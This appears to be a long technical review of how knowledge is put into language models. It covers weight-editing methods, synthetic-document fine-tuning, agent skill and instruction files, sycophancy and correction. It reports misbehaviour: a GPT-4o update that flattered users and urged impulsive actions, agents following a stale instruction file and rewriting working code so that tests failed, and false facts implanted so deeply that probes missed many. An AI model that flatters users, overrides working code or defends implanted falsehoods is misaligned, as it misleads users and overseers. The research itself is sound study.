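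Retraining the whole model would also update the fact, but it would take an enormous amount of computing for one fact. Ordinary further training, called fine-tuning, takes less computing but often damages other knowledge. Developers can instead supply the fact as text with each question, which leaves the weights unchanged, but the system then has to find and read the right text before every answer. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* that this slows down each answer, whereas a model with edited weights runs as fast as the original.

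### How ROME rewrites one fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). The researchers first looked for the place where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls a fact. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. The researchers gave the model the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal values. They then added random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle", so that the model was no longer likely to answer "Seattle". Keeping the noise, they restored the recorded values for one token at one layer at a time, to see which ones brought back the answer.

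Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the values in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Much of this effect came from the feed-forward modules, small two-step networks inside each layer.

ROME treats the second weight matrix of one such module, W, as a store of keys and values. The module's first step turns the subject into a list of numbers, the key k. Multiplying the key by W gives another list, the value Wk, which carries what the model associates with that subject. ROME changes W so that the subject's key returns a new value:

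W' = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

W' is the edited matrix, k* is the subject's key and v* is the value it should return. The difference v* − Wk* is therefore the error the edit must remove. C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys the model produces when reading a sample of Wikipedia. It measures how heavily other knowledge uses each direction. C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, and ᵀ turns a column into a row. Multiplying a column by a row gives a matrix of rank one, hence the method's name.

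ROME computes k* by placing the subject's name after each of 50 short random openings and averaging the keys at the name's last token. It then searches for a v* that makes the new answer likely while keeping the model's completions of "[subject] is a" close to the originals.

A two-dimensional example shows what the formula does. Let C be the identity matrix, which removes it from the formula, and let W be the identity too, so that every key at first returns itself. Suppose k* = (2, 1) and v* = (2, 6). The error is (0, 5) and k*ᵀk* is 5. The update is therefore the column (0, 5) times the row (2, 1), divided by 5, which is a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (2, 1). Adding it to W gives

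W' = [1 0; 2 2]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Now W'k* is (2, 2 × 2 + 2 × 1), or (2, 6), as intended. The key (1, −2), which is at right angles to k*, still returns itself. But the key (1, 0), which might belong to another subject, used to return (1, 0) and now returns (1, 2).

An edit therefore changes the output for every key that overlaps with the one it targets. The matrix C reduces this damage by moving the change away from heavily used directions. If most other keys lay along the first axis, so that C had 4 and 1 on its diagonal, the output for (1, 0) would move by 1.25 instead of 2.

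Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements, one at a time, from CounterFact, a dataset they built for the purpose. They used false statements so that the model could not have learned them already. After the edit, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100 per cent of cases, and in 96.4 per cent when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects whose answers should not change, it gave the true answer the higher probability in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. Fine-tuning one layer did about as well on the edited facts, but the figure for similar subjects fell to 40.4 per cent.

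ROME handles only one fact at a time, and Meng and colleagues intended it as a research tool. It also works in only one direction. Editing what the model says about the Space Needle does not change its answer when asked for Seattle's best-known landmark, because that question starts from a different key. The tracing also does not necessarily find the best layer to edit. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that overall scores in sequences of ten edits were 7.9 per cent higher on average when a gradient method chose the layers.

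### Many edits at once: MEMIT and AlphaEdit

MEMIT, a later method from some of the same researchers, inserts thousands of facts together and spreads the changes over several layers. It gives up ROME's exact fit for a compromise between new and old knowledge. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, write a general version of its objective as

λ₁‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ₂‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

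Δ is the change to the weights. K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and values of the new facts, while K₀ and V₀ hold those the model should keep. The double bars with a 2 mean the sum of the squared errors, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative importance of the two parts. The best Δ is

Δ = λ₁RK₁ᵀ(λ₁K₁K₁ᵀ + λ₂K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹, with R = V₁ − WK₁

In the two-dimensional example, if λ₁ and λ₂ are both 1 and K₀K₀ᵀ is the identity, the edited key returns about (2, 5.17) instead of (2, 6). The edit falls slightly short because the method also limits disturbance to other knowledge.

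*AlphaEdit* (2024) goes further and allows changes only in directions perpendicular to all the preserved keys (the keys' null space). Suppose the sample of preserved keys contains only multiples of (1, 0). AlphaEdit can then change only the second column of W. The table compares the result with ROME's, leaving out AlphaEdit's penalties on large changes and on disturbing earlier edits.

| Key | Original output | After ROME | After AlphaEdit |
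|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), the edited subject | (2, 1) | (2, 6) | (2, 6) |
| (1, 0), in the sample | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1), not in the sample | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 6) |

AlphaEdit leaves the output for the sampled key unchanged, but moves the output for the unsampled key five times as far as ROME does. Its mathematical guarantee holds only for the sample of knowledge that the developers used to calculate the null space.

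### Rewording, consequences and realistic questions

When one fact changes, others usually change too. If Lionel Messi joins a new team, he may also play in a different league and live in a different country. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these changes *ripple effects* and built a set of 5,000 edits to test for them.

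One of their examples gives the musician Prince an additional sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. After the edit, the model should also name Prince as Carminowe's sibling. It should take Carminowe into account when asked about the professions of Prince's siblings, or about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince). The edit should apply when a question uses Prince's full name, Prince Roger Nelson. The model should still name Tyka Nelson as his sister, and its answer about who his mother is should not change.

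Cohen and colleagues tried three editing methods on five models, and the methods did poorly on most of these criteria. Larger models handled the consequences better. Edits to popular subjects led to more logical errors. Stating the new fact in the prompt gave the best results, though these also left much room for improvement.

Even the basic success rates depend on generous scoring. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, collected 19,249 questions from ordinary question-answering tests. They took those a model had answered wrongly and used six methods to edit in the correct answers, one at a time. Llama-2-7b-chat then answered only 38.5 per cent of them correctly on average, whereas earlier studies had reported about 96 per cent. It answered 58.5 per cent correctly after editing with ROME and 55.2 per cent with MEMIT.

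The same edits scored about 96 per cent when Yang and colleagues used the older scoring, so the new questions were not the main reason for the lower score. The older scoring feeds the model the correct answer token by token, whatever the model produces, so an early mistake cannot lead to others. It also cuts off the reply at the length of the correct answer. When asked when April Fools' Day ends, one edited model replied, "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", and the older scoring would have covered only "April 1st".

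Some models therefore lost marks because they gave the new answer and then continued writing. With Llama 3 and a prompt that included instructions, a judge marked 78.3 per cent of ROME's answers right from the opening words alone, and 55.6 per cent from the full reply. The lower figure is more relevant to users, who see the full reply.

Ren and colleagues used similarly realistic scoring in 2026 and also tested SCR, a method that retrieves new facts as text and leaves the weights unchanged. The table shows their results, in per cent, for a sequence of edits to a model trained to reason step by step.

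| Method | Edited fact | Reworded | Consequences | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 15.5 |
| ROME | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| SCR (retrieved text) | 90.0 | 90.0 | 45.3 | 15.5 |

AlphaEdit taught the model nearly half the facts but hardly any of their consequences, and it halved the model's score on unrelated facts. An edited model sometimes began with the new answer and then returned to the old one as it reasoned, or invented an explanation to reconcile the two. SCR did far better but also missed more than half of the consequences.

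### After thousands of edits

A company that corrected its model every day would soon accumulate hundreds of edits. When Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 edits one after another, average accuracy on the edited questions fell to about 9 per cent. ROME and MEMIT scored no more than 0.2 per cent on any of the three models. The best method, a restricted form of fine-tuning, averaged 40.5 per cent.

AlphaEdit's designers had tested it with up to 3,000 edits. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed the method's main results with 2,000 edits in batches of 100. Llama 3 gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 99.3 per cent of cases, although its score on similar facts fell from 89.5 to 69.0 per cent. After 5,000 edits, the new answer had the higher probability in only 49.0 per cent of cases, about what chance would give. By 10,000 edits,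 the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had dropped from about 0.6 to near 0.1. It had also become much worse at distinguishing requests it should refuse from harmless ones that sound dangerous.

The exact number of edits at which AlphaEdit fails is uncertain. An older model, GPT-J, also fell to about 48 per cent at 5,000 edits but was back at 97.8 per cent at 10,000, and Suresh and Hariharan could not say whether the recovery was real. AlphaEdit failed even at 2,000 edits on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, two newer models with different internal structures.

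Liu and colleagues found that both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 edits applied one at a time. They link the failures to growth in the weights. The size of the weights can grow in proportion to the number of edits if each edit ignores the previous ones, and with the logarithm of that number if each edit tries to protect them, as AlphaEdit does. After every edit, their remedy calculates the weights that MEMIT would have produced from all the edits so far in a single batch, which puts a fixed limit on the growth.

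With this method, Qwen3-8B still gave the new answer to 91.3 per cent of the original prompts after 10,000 CounterFact edits. Its MMLU score was 70.5 per cent, compared with 72.5 after the first 1,000. The model did not collapse, which is a large advance on earlier methods, but the edits were imprecise. It gave the new answer to only 49.0 per cent of reworded prompts and scored 8.8 per cent for leaving unrelated answers unchanged.

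The method also helps assurance because the batch calculation adds up one contribution per edit. The order of the edits therefore makes no difference, apart from rounding errors, and a developer could withdraw a mistaken edit by recalculating the sum without it. Both properties hold only if the developer calculates each contribution from the original model and edits either a single layer or several layers independently.

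Ren and colleagues offer another explanation for the collapse. They argue that some directions in a model's internal representation normally carry very weak signals, which even a small edit can overwhelm. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, find that repeated edits disrupt the dominant directions of the weight matrices, on which general abilities depend. Their method protects those directions, and they tested it with up to 20,000 edits. The two explanations concern different parts of the computation, so both may be right.

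Editing can also damage a model in ways that the usual tests miss. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, studied whether edited models rely on their stored knowledge or on a document that contradicts it. He made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on 174 facts that he had not edited, supplying passages that were true, outdated or deliberately misleading.

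A cautious form of fine-tuning left the model's MMLU score unchanged at 62.75 per cent, but made its confidence a much poorer guide to whether it had chosen correctly. Random weight changes of the same size had almost no such effect. In a harder test, where the documents retrieved for each question were one correct, one outdated and one misleading, accuracy fell from 59.2 per cent to 47.1 per cent after this fine-tuning and to 45.4 per cent after MEMIT. Real searches would seldom return this combination, so the drop may be a different size in ordinary use.

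Three of the five combinations of model and method that Anand tried fell to the level of guessing on MMLU, although every edit still appeared successful and similar facts looked intact. One of the three was AlphaEdit on Qwen, for which Anand had calculated the necessary statistics from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000. The smaller sample may have contributed to that failure, but the tests of the edits and of similar facts still did not detect it.

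### Teaching a fact through synthetic documents

Developers can also teach a model a fact by training it on many documents that take the fact for granted, much as it learned everything else. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared this method, *synthetic document fine-tuning*, with AlphaEdit and with prompts written to be as convincing as possible. They used 24 false facts, ranging from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, for about $80. The researchers mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture.

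They measured what they call "belief depth" in three ways. *Generality* is whether the model uses the fact in related work. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should use that figure when writing oven software and account for it when estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. *Robustness* is whether the fact survives a challenge, such as an instruction to reason from first principles or a four-turn debate with another model. To test *internal representation*, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to separate true statements from false ones using the model's internal values, then applied the probes to the implanted fact.

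Prompting did well on generality, but the model often abandoned the fact under pressure. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often changing one aspect of a fact without the rest. Synthetic documents did well on both generality and robustness, except with some of the most absurd facts. Longer reasoning did not weaken the implanted facts, at least up to about 1,200 tokens.

Ordinary probes classified most of the false facts implanted through prompts and synthetic documents as true. The researchers then trained stricter probes to detect implanted falsehoods. These probes detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all the synthetic-document facts about events after the model's original training and three of the five about earlier events.

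The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because it is designed for single statements, and Slocum and colleagues had to split several paragraphs of background into separate edits. Using more rewrites of each statement did not help, however. The facts they inserted were also false, so the methods had to override much of what the models had already learned. Correcting a genuine error should often be easier, because the truth fits the rest of what the model has learned.

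Deeply implanting a fact is useful if the fact is true, but if an expert supplies a false one, the model may confidently defend it when an operator later objects. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that models abandoned facts given in a prompt more easily than implanted ones when challenged, even after being specially trained to accept them.

Provenance also has little effect on the training. Slocum and colleagues replaced the people and institutions in the documents with well-known ones, fictional ones, or none at all, and found no difference. Even adding a note that a document was false weakened the effect only for the most absurd claims. Whoever chooses the documents therefore has to check the facts, because the model can't be relied on to discount a poor source.

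Implanted facts can also appear in answers where they aren't relevant. One model, taught a false story about the approval of a drug called Relyvrio, mentioned the drug when asked for advice on a career in health policy. Adding ordinary web pages to the training data and putting a marker at the start of each synthetic document reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

### What an edit does to earlier test results

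Every edit to the weights creates a new configuration, so earlier test results no longer apply automatically, even if the edit concerned only one fact. Testing only that fact and neighbouring facts may not be enough to justify keeping those results.

Under ROME's formula, an edit changes the output for any key that overlaps with the target key, whatever the subject. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) argues that side effects mainly reach facts that are close to the edited one inside the model, and these may not be close to it in meaning. A tester who checks other facts about Seattle may therefore miss the side effects.

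The tester could calculate the overlaps for a large collection of prompts and check the ones most affected. But this calculation treats each layer separately, and Anand found that MEMIT's damage came from the changes to all five layers combined. The changes to any one layer had almost no effect on their own. AlphaEdit's proof doesn't rule out damage either, because it covers only the sampled knowledge.

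The argument is stronger when the edits stay outside the original weights. GRACE, one of the methods that Yang and colleagues tested, keeps its edits in a separate store. After 1,000 edits, its answers to unrelated questions were intact, but it answered only about 2 per cent of the edited questions correctly. On current evidence, retrieved text offers a better compromise.

Testing an edited model only near the edit is not justified, even after a single change to its weights. In Ren and colleagues' study, one ROME edit lowered the reasoning model's score on unrelated facts from 15.5 to 3 per cent. Yang and colleagues saw only minor side effects from single edits to other models, but a developer cannot tell in advance whether an edit will have minor or serious side effects.

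A developer can retest an edited model broadly without collecting new expert labels, by giving the old and new models the same inputs and counting how often their answers differ. If the old model failed in a fraction p of cases and the edit changes the answer in a fraction q, the new model fails in at most p + q. Suppose the old model passed all of 299 representative tests, and the two models then agree on all of 299 fresh inputs. The first result supports a limit of 1 per cent on p, and the second a limit of 1 per cent on q, each with 95 per cent confidence. Together, they support the claim that the new model fails in less than 2 per cent of cases, with at least 90 per cent confidence. Someone may still have to judge whether two differently worded replies mean the same thing.

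The developer should make this comparison with the last fully tested version rather than the version before the latest edit, because a thousand edits that each changed 0.1 per cent of answers could together change every answer. The inputs should also include requests that the model ought to refuse and documents that contradict each other, because edits can damage the model's ability to handle these even when it still answers ordinary questions correctly.

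All this assumes that the assessor knows about the edit. A ROME edit leaves a rank-one pattern in the weights, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how an assessor can use that pattern to identify the edited layer and the kind of fact that was changed. A log of every edit, with its author and reason, would be simpler and would also cover edits made by other methods.

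## Instructing a language-model agent in plain words: skill files, memory and corrections

Most people give a language model knowledge by writing it in plain words in the text the model reads, rather than by changing the model's weights. This is the usual way to instruct an *agent*, a language model with tools for carrying out long tasks by itself, such as adding a feature to a program or analysing a company's accounts. A specialist can tell an agent how her profession does a job, and a supervisor can correct it halfway through. But the agent may overlook the text, misread it, or follow it when the text is wrong.

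### What the model reads, and with what authority

Each session starts with an empty *context window*, the text that a model can take into account at one time. The *harness*, the software that connects the model to its tools, puts instructions into the window and later adds whatever the tools return. The table lists the main kinds of text that enter the window. Most of its details come from Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, a guide to Claude Code, the company's programming agent.

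| Kind of text | Usual author | When the model reads it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The organisation, the project team or the user | At the start of every session | Until somebody edits the file |
| Skill file | A specialist, or another model | When the user calls for it or the agent thinks it relevant | Until somebody edits the file |
| Saved memory | The agent, after a correction or a discovery | At the start of every session | Until somebody edits or deletes it |
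| Retrieved document | Anyone | When the agent opens it | The current session |
| Correction in conversation | The operator | At once | The current session, unless the agent saves it |

Claude Code reads the organisation's policy first, then the user's personal instructions, then the project's file, and finally the user's private notes on that project. It joins them, so a later instruction does not erase an earlier one. If two instructions conflict, the model may follow one arbitrarily. Anthropic describes this text as "context, not enforced configuration". A company that must prevent an action has to block it in the software's settings, which apply regardless of the model's output.

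The agent saves memories by default and selects which corrections to keep. It loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its notes in each new session. A user who corrects one piece of work may therefore change later work without meaning to.

Some text also carries more authority than other text. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, each instruction has a level, and the company's models should follow the higher-level instruction when two conflict. UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions* lists the levels from highest to lowest as root, system, developer and user. OpenAI sets the root rules, and neither the developers who build products on the model nor their users can override them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also contains defaults that developers or users can change.

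Xu and Wu (2026) point out in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* that text a tool returns, such as a retrieved document, has no authority of its own. Developers train models to rank it low because web pages and shared files can contain malicious instructions. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) notes that researchers have also found such instructions in public skill collections. Ranking sources by authority helps when people want different things, but it helps less when they disagree about a fact, because the person with more authority may know less.

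### Skill files from specialists

A *skill file* contains instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts and reference material. The agent first sees a name and a one-line description, and opens the rest if the skill looks useful. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skill files on 87 tasks in eight fields, including cybersecurity, finance and natural science. Contributors supplied skills for each task from public collections or their own experience. Eighteen combinations of model and harness attempted every task three times with the skills and three times without, and a program checked the results.

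Skills raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. By subject, the gain ranged from 9.7 points in mathematics to 28.8 in natural science. One task was to identify flood risks from US river measurements. Agents without the skill improvised statistical methods and succeeded in 1.9 per cent of attempts. The skill named the distribution that US government hydrologists use for flood frequency and explained how to fit it, which a hydrologist could have told a new colleague in a minute. Agents with the skill succeeded in 68.5 per cent of attempts.

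An ordinary user should expect smaller gains, because these results are for good skills on tasks that call for them. Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and took their skills from the top quarter by quality. On their quality scale of 0 to 12, the benchmark's skills averaged 10.1 and public skills averaged 6.2. They also did not compare the skills with irrelevant text of the same length.

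For three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also had the agent write its own skills and then attempt the task in a fresh session. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Agent | No skills | Model-written skills | Skills curated by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

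Bad advice explains only part of the drop. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini runs the researchers examined, the agent never opened the skills. An unopened file is unlikely to cause an 11-point drop, so something else about those runs probably differed too. With Claude Code, writing the skill sometimes took effort away from the task.

When an agent did use a model-written skill, it could accept the skill's claims without checking them. One such skill stated that the measurements in a 3D scan were in millimetres and included a script to convert them. Two runs used the script and submitted a mass that differed from the expected answer by a factor of about a thousand. The curated skill had warned against assuming millimetres. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the marking to accept the millimetre reading as well, so whether the answer was wrong is open to dispute, but neither run checked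 the assumption.

Models can write good skills if they revise them. *Skill∞* (2026) describes a method that automatically improves a generic skill. With the resulting skills, the agent succeeded in 60.7 per cent of attempts on SkillsBench, compared with 56.4 per cent with human-curated skills, 45.5 per cent with no skill and 42.9 per cent with skills it wrote for itself. Specialists may therefore have an advantage mainly because they know from experience what works, and a machine can partly replace that experience with repeated trials when a program can mark the results.

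### When a skill makes an agent worse

Success fell on 13 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks when agents had skills. Li and colleagues blame skills that prescribe one correct but laborious procedure without specifying when a simpler one will do. But the evidence that skills did harm on any one of these tasks is weak. Agents attempted each task 54 times with skills and 54 times without, so the largest drop, 7.4 percentage points, amounts to four fewer successes.

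Other studies show clearer harm, particularly when a skill suits a different model from the one using it. *Skill Transfer* (2026) gave smaller models skills built around a stronger one. GPT-5.4 mini's score on spreadsheet tasks fell from 48.0 to 39.5 per cent, and GPT-4.1 mini's score on questions about office documents fell from 17.1 to 8.6 per cent. The skills left out steps that the stronger model took without being told, much as Feigenbaum's experts knew more than they could say. Adding the missing steps helped the weaker models and also the stronger one, whose spreadsheet score rose from 67.5 per cent with the original skill to between 76.5 and 81.3 per cent with the adapted ones.

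Skills can also pass on a weak model's habits. In *WikiSkill* (2026), skills that a small Qwen model developed cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's score from 50.5 to 18.1 per cent, while skills from a larger Qwen model raised it to 63.4. A skill's test results with one model are therefore poor evidence of how it will work with another, so a company that upgrades its model has to test its skills again.

Outside a benchmark, an agent must also find the right skill. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) made this search progressively harder on 84 of the SkillsBench tasks. The table shows success rates for Claude Opus 4.6, in per cent.

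| Skills available | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Curated skills, with an order to load them all | 55.4 |
| Curated skills, which the agent could load or ignore | 51.2 |
| Curated skills mixed with distracting ones | 43.5 |
| Whatever the agent found among 34,000 public skills plus the curated ones | 40.1 |
| Whatever it found among the public skills alone | 38.4 |
| None | 35.4 |

When Claude had only public skills to search, it gained three points and loaded a skill in just 16 per cent of runs. Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 did slightly worse than with no skills, but only by about five and two runs out of 252, so the differences may be due to chance. Li and colleagues, who mostly tested newer models, found that agents usually opened curated skills placed beside a task. Agents may therefore have more trouble finding a suitable skill than deciding to open one.

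More instruction is not necessarily better either. In SkillsBench, tasks with one to three skills gained 18 to 19 points, and those with four or more gained 10.1. The five tasks with the longest documentation gained only 0.7. These were different tasks, so length may not be the cause.

### Instruction files for programming agents

Software teams write standing instructions for agents in files named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found such a file in 26.3 per cent of the 22,854 popular, active projects it checked on the code-hosting site GitHub in October 2026. The instructions typically explain how to build the program, which coding conventions to follow and what to test before declaring a job finished.

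Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether instruction files help agents fix bugs and add features. They gave four agents 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written such files, and 300 tasks from projects without them. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Files written by a language model lowered it by 2 points on the first set of tasks and 0.5 on the second, also within the range of chance. The developers' files did significantly better than the model's (p = 0.038). The model's files increased the cost of running the agents by 20 to 23 per cent, and the developers' files increased it by up to 19 per cent.

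The agents did follow the files. They used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never when it did not. They also ran more tests and read more of the program. The extra work seldom turned a failure into a success, perhaps because an agent can learn most of what such a file contains by reading the code. But the study measured only whether the finished program passed its tests, and a file that makes new code match a team's conventions may be worth having even if it never changes a test result.

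*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no measurable effect in 288 runs on 17 tasks. Claude Code passed 53.3 per cent of the time without a context file and 55.6 per cent with one, while OpenAI's Codex passed 58.8 and 56.9 per cent. The study was so small that it would have missed even a 30-point effect almost half the time. In the near misses that Khatri examined, the agents had generally failed through poor design or faulty programming, which no fact about the project would have fixed. In one project, though, the file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code then ran the full set less often and finished about 23 per cent sooner, but with only five tasks this too may be chance.

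An instruction that was correct when written can later become wrong. Xu and Wu built 40 small projects in which the instruction file contradicted the existing code, for example by asking for "print" statements when every module used a logging system. They asked Claude Code, with Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, with GPT-6 Sol, to add a feature to each project. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1 per cent of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

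Xu and Wu attribute this to authority. The harness delivers the file as an instruction and the code as the output of a tool, so the model gives the file priority even when the code is better evidence. They added one sentence to the user's instructions, telling the agent to follow the code when it conflicts with the file and to report the conflict. The agents followed the code in 91.4 per cent of choices and rewrote nothing.

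The sentence worked because the file was the outdated source in all 40 projects. But a team may also write "use logging" because it wants to get rid of old print statements, and then the same sentence would preserve the habit of using them. An agent that has only the file and the code cannot tell which situation it is in. A date and a reason beside each instruction would often settle it, and if they do not, the agent should ask.

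### Models that give way

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users or please them at the expense of accuracy. It makes a model as easy to mislead as to correct. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) challenged three small models on questions they had answered correctly even when the options were reordered. An objection with no content overturned 38.6 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's answers, 10.7 per cent of Mistral 7B's and 0.8 per cent of Gemma 2 9B's. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports from earlier research that suggesting a particular wrong answer usually has more effect than expressing doubt, and that repeated objections overturn more answers.

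Measuring how a model responds to doubt requires counting the wrong answers it corrects as well as the right answers it abandons. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked four small models multiple-choice questions and replied to every answer, right or wrong, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B could use at most 96 tokens to respond, it abandoned 8.4 per cent of its right answers and corrected 12.3 per cent of its wrong ones. Accuracy fell by 1.3 points, a change small enough to be due to chance. With up to 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6 per cent of its right answers but corrected 43.2 per cent of its wrong ones, and accuracy rose from 66.0 to 71.7 per cent.

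The objection contained no information, so the improvement came from the models working through the question again. A test that cuts the reply short will therefore make pushback look more harmful than it is. But even with long replies, Qwen3-4B gave up 11.3 per cent of the right answers it had been at least 90 per cent confident in. These results come from small models and a single wording of the objection, and larger models may behave differently.

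Developers can make a model sycophantic by training it on what users like. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback." When a user approves of a reply, the developer learns only that the reply was welcome. Through training, some users' preferences then affected the answers everyone received.

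### Corrections that have no effect

Models also ignore correct feedback. *Seq@K* (2026) gave models feedback on failed attempts and examined their revisions. Some revisions changed parts that the feedback had not questioned. Others addressed the feedback but broke something that had worked. On programming tasks, models from DeepSeek and Qwen were the most likely to resubmit a failed answer unchanged.

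One cause may be that a language model tends to repeat text it has just seen. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), six small models became more likely to issue a faulty command after seeing it fail. They repeated it word for word in 19 per cent of cases, although none would have written it at that point before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the command in the transcript, regardless of the error message's content. The corrections in this study came from software, but an operator who quotes a mistake to correct it may cause the same problem.

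A specific correction works better than a vague one. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) planted errors in answers and varied how much the user's reply explained. Without a reply, Gemini 3 Flash dealt with the error in 81.7 per cent of cases. A vaguer reply raised this to 84.9 per cent and a more specific one to 90.9 per cent, which still left about one error in eleven. For one type of error, the model did slightly worse with the vaguer reply than with no reply.

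*Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) looked at points in games where a model had misread evidence it already had. Advice to check its work did not improve the model's next step, but a note stating the missed fact did. Over whole games, a package that included such notes raised the average score only from 18.84 to 19.19, well within the margin of error. The model could use a correction when it received it and still lose the game for other reasons.

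Making a model less likely to change its answers is a poor cure for sycophancy. Lee altered Qwen3-4B's internal numerical values, which cut the rate at which it abandoned right answers from 6.1 per cent to zero. The rate at which it corrected wrong answers also fell, from 13.8 to 1.5 per cent, and its accuracy stayed the same. The model had to answer without reasoning in this test, so it had little basis for telling good objections from bad ones.

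### When to accept an objection

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right. Its operator objects to 80 of the 100 wrong answers, always supplying the right one, and to 10 per cent of the right answers, or 90. If the model accepts every objection, it ends up with 900 + 80 − 90 = 890 right answers, and its accuracy falls from 90 to 89 per cent. If the operator objects to only 2 per cent of the right answers, or 18, and the model still accepts every objection, accuracy rises to 96.2 per cent.

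The first operator catches four in five of the model's errors and objects to only one in ten of its correct answers. More than half of his objections are still false, because the model gives nine times as many correct answers as wrong ones.

In general, let a be the model's accuracy, h the share of its errors that the operator corrects, and f the share of its correct answers that he disputes. Accepting every objection gives an accuracy of

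a + (1 − a)h − af

which is an improvement only if f is less than h(1 − a)/a. Lee uses the same calculation to work out when pushback helps. Here the limit on f is 8.9 per cent. If the model improves to 99 per cent accuracy, the limit falls to 0.8 per cent, and the careful operator with 2 per cent false objections would drag it down to 97.8 per cent. A company that upgrades its model may therefore need to give the same operators less power to overrule it.

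The model can do better by accepting only some objections. Suppose it is 98 per cent accurate on half of the questions and 82 per cent accurate on the other half, and can tell which half a question belongs to. The first operator raises 8 valid objections and 49 false ones on the easy half, and 72 valid and 41 false on the hard half. If the model accepts objections only on the hard half, its accuracy rises to 93.1 per cent. This requires the model to have reliable confidence and act on it, which Lee's results suggest cannot be taken for granted.

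Checking each objection is better still. If a check accepts 90 per cent of valid objections and 20 per cent of false ones, the same operator raises accuracy to 95.4 per cent. A perfect check would give 98 per cent, because he never notices the other 20 errors.

These figures give every mistake the same weight, which is wrong for the remote agent in Austin. If the agent wrongly says that a school bus's signals are active, the car waits for no reason, but if the agent wrongly says that they are inactive, the car may hit a child. The software could accept an answer of "active" immediately and require confirmation of "inactive".

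### Reasons, evidence and the right to instruct

An agent told only "that's wrong" can do little with the correction, but one told "we switched to logging in March" can check the reason against the project's history. Zarzycki estimates that 74.0 per cent of the directives in instruction files give no reason, and that only 10.8 per cent of projects with such files cite an incident or other evidence anywhere in them.

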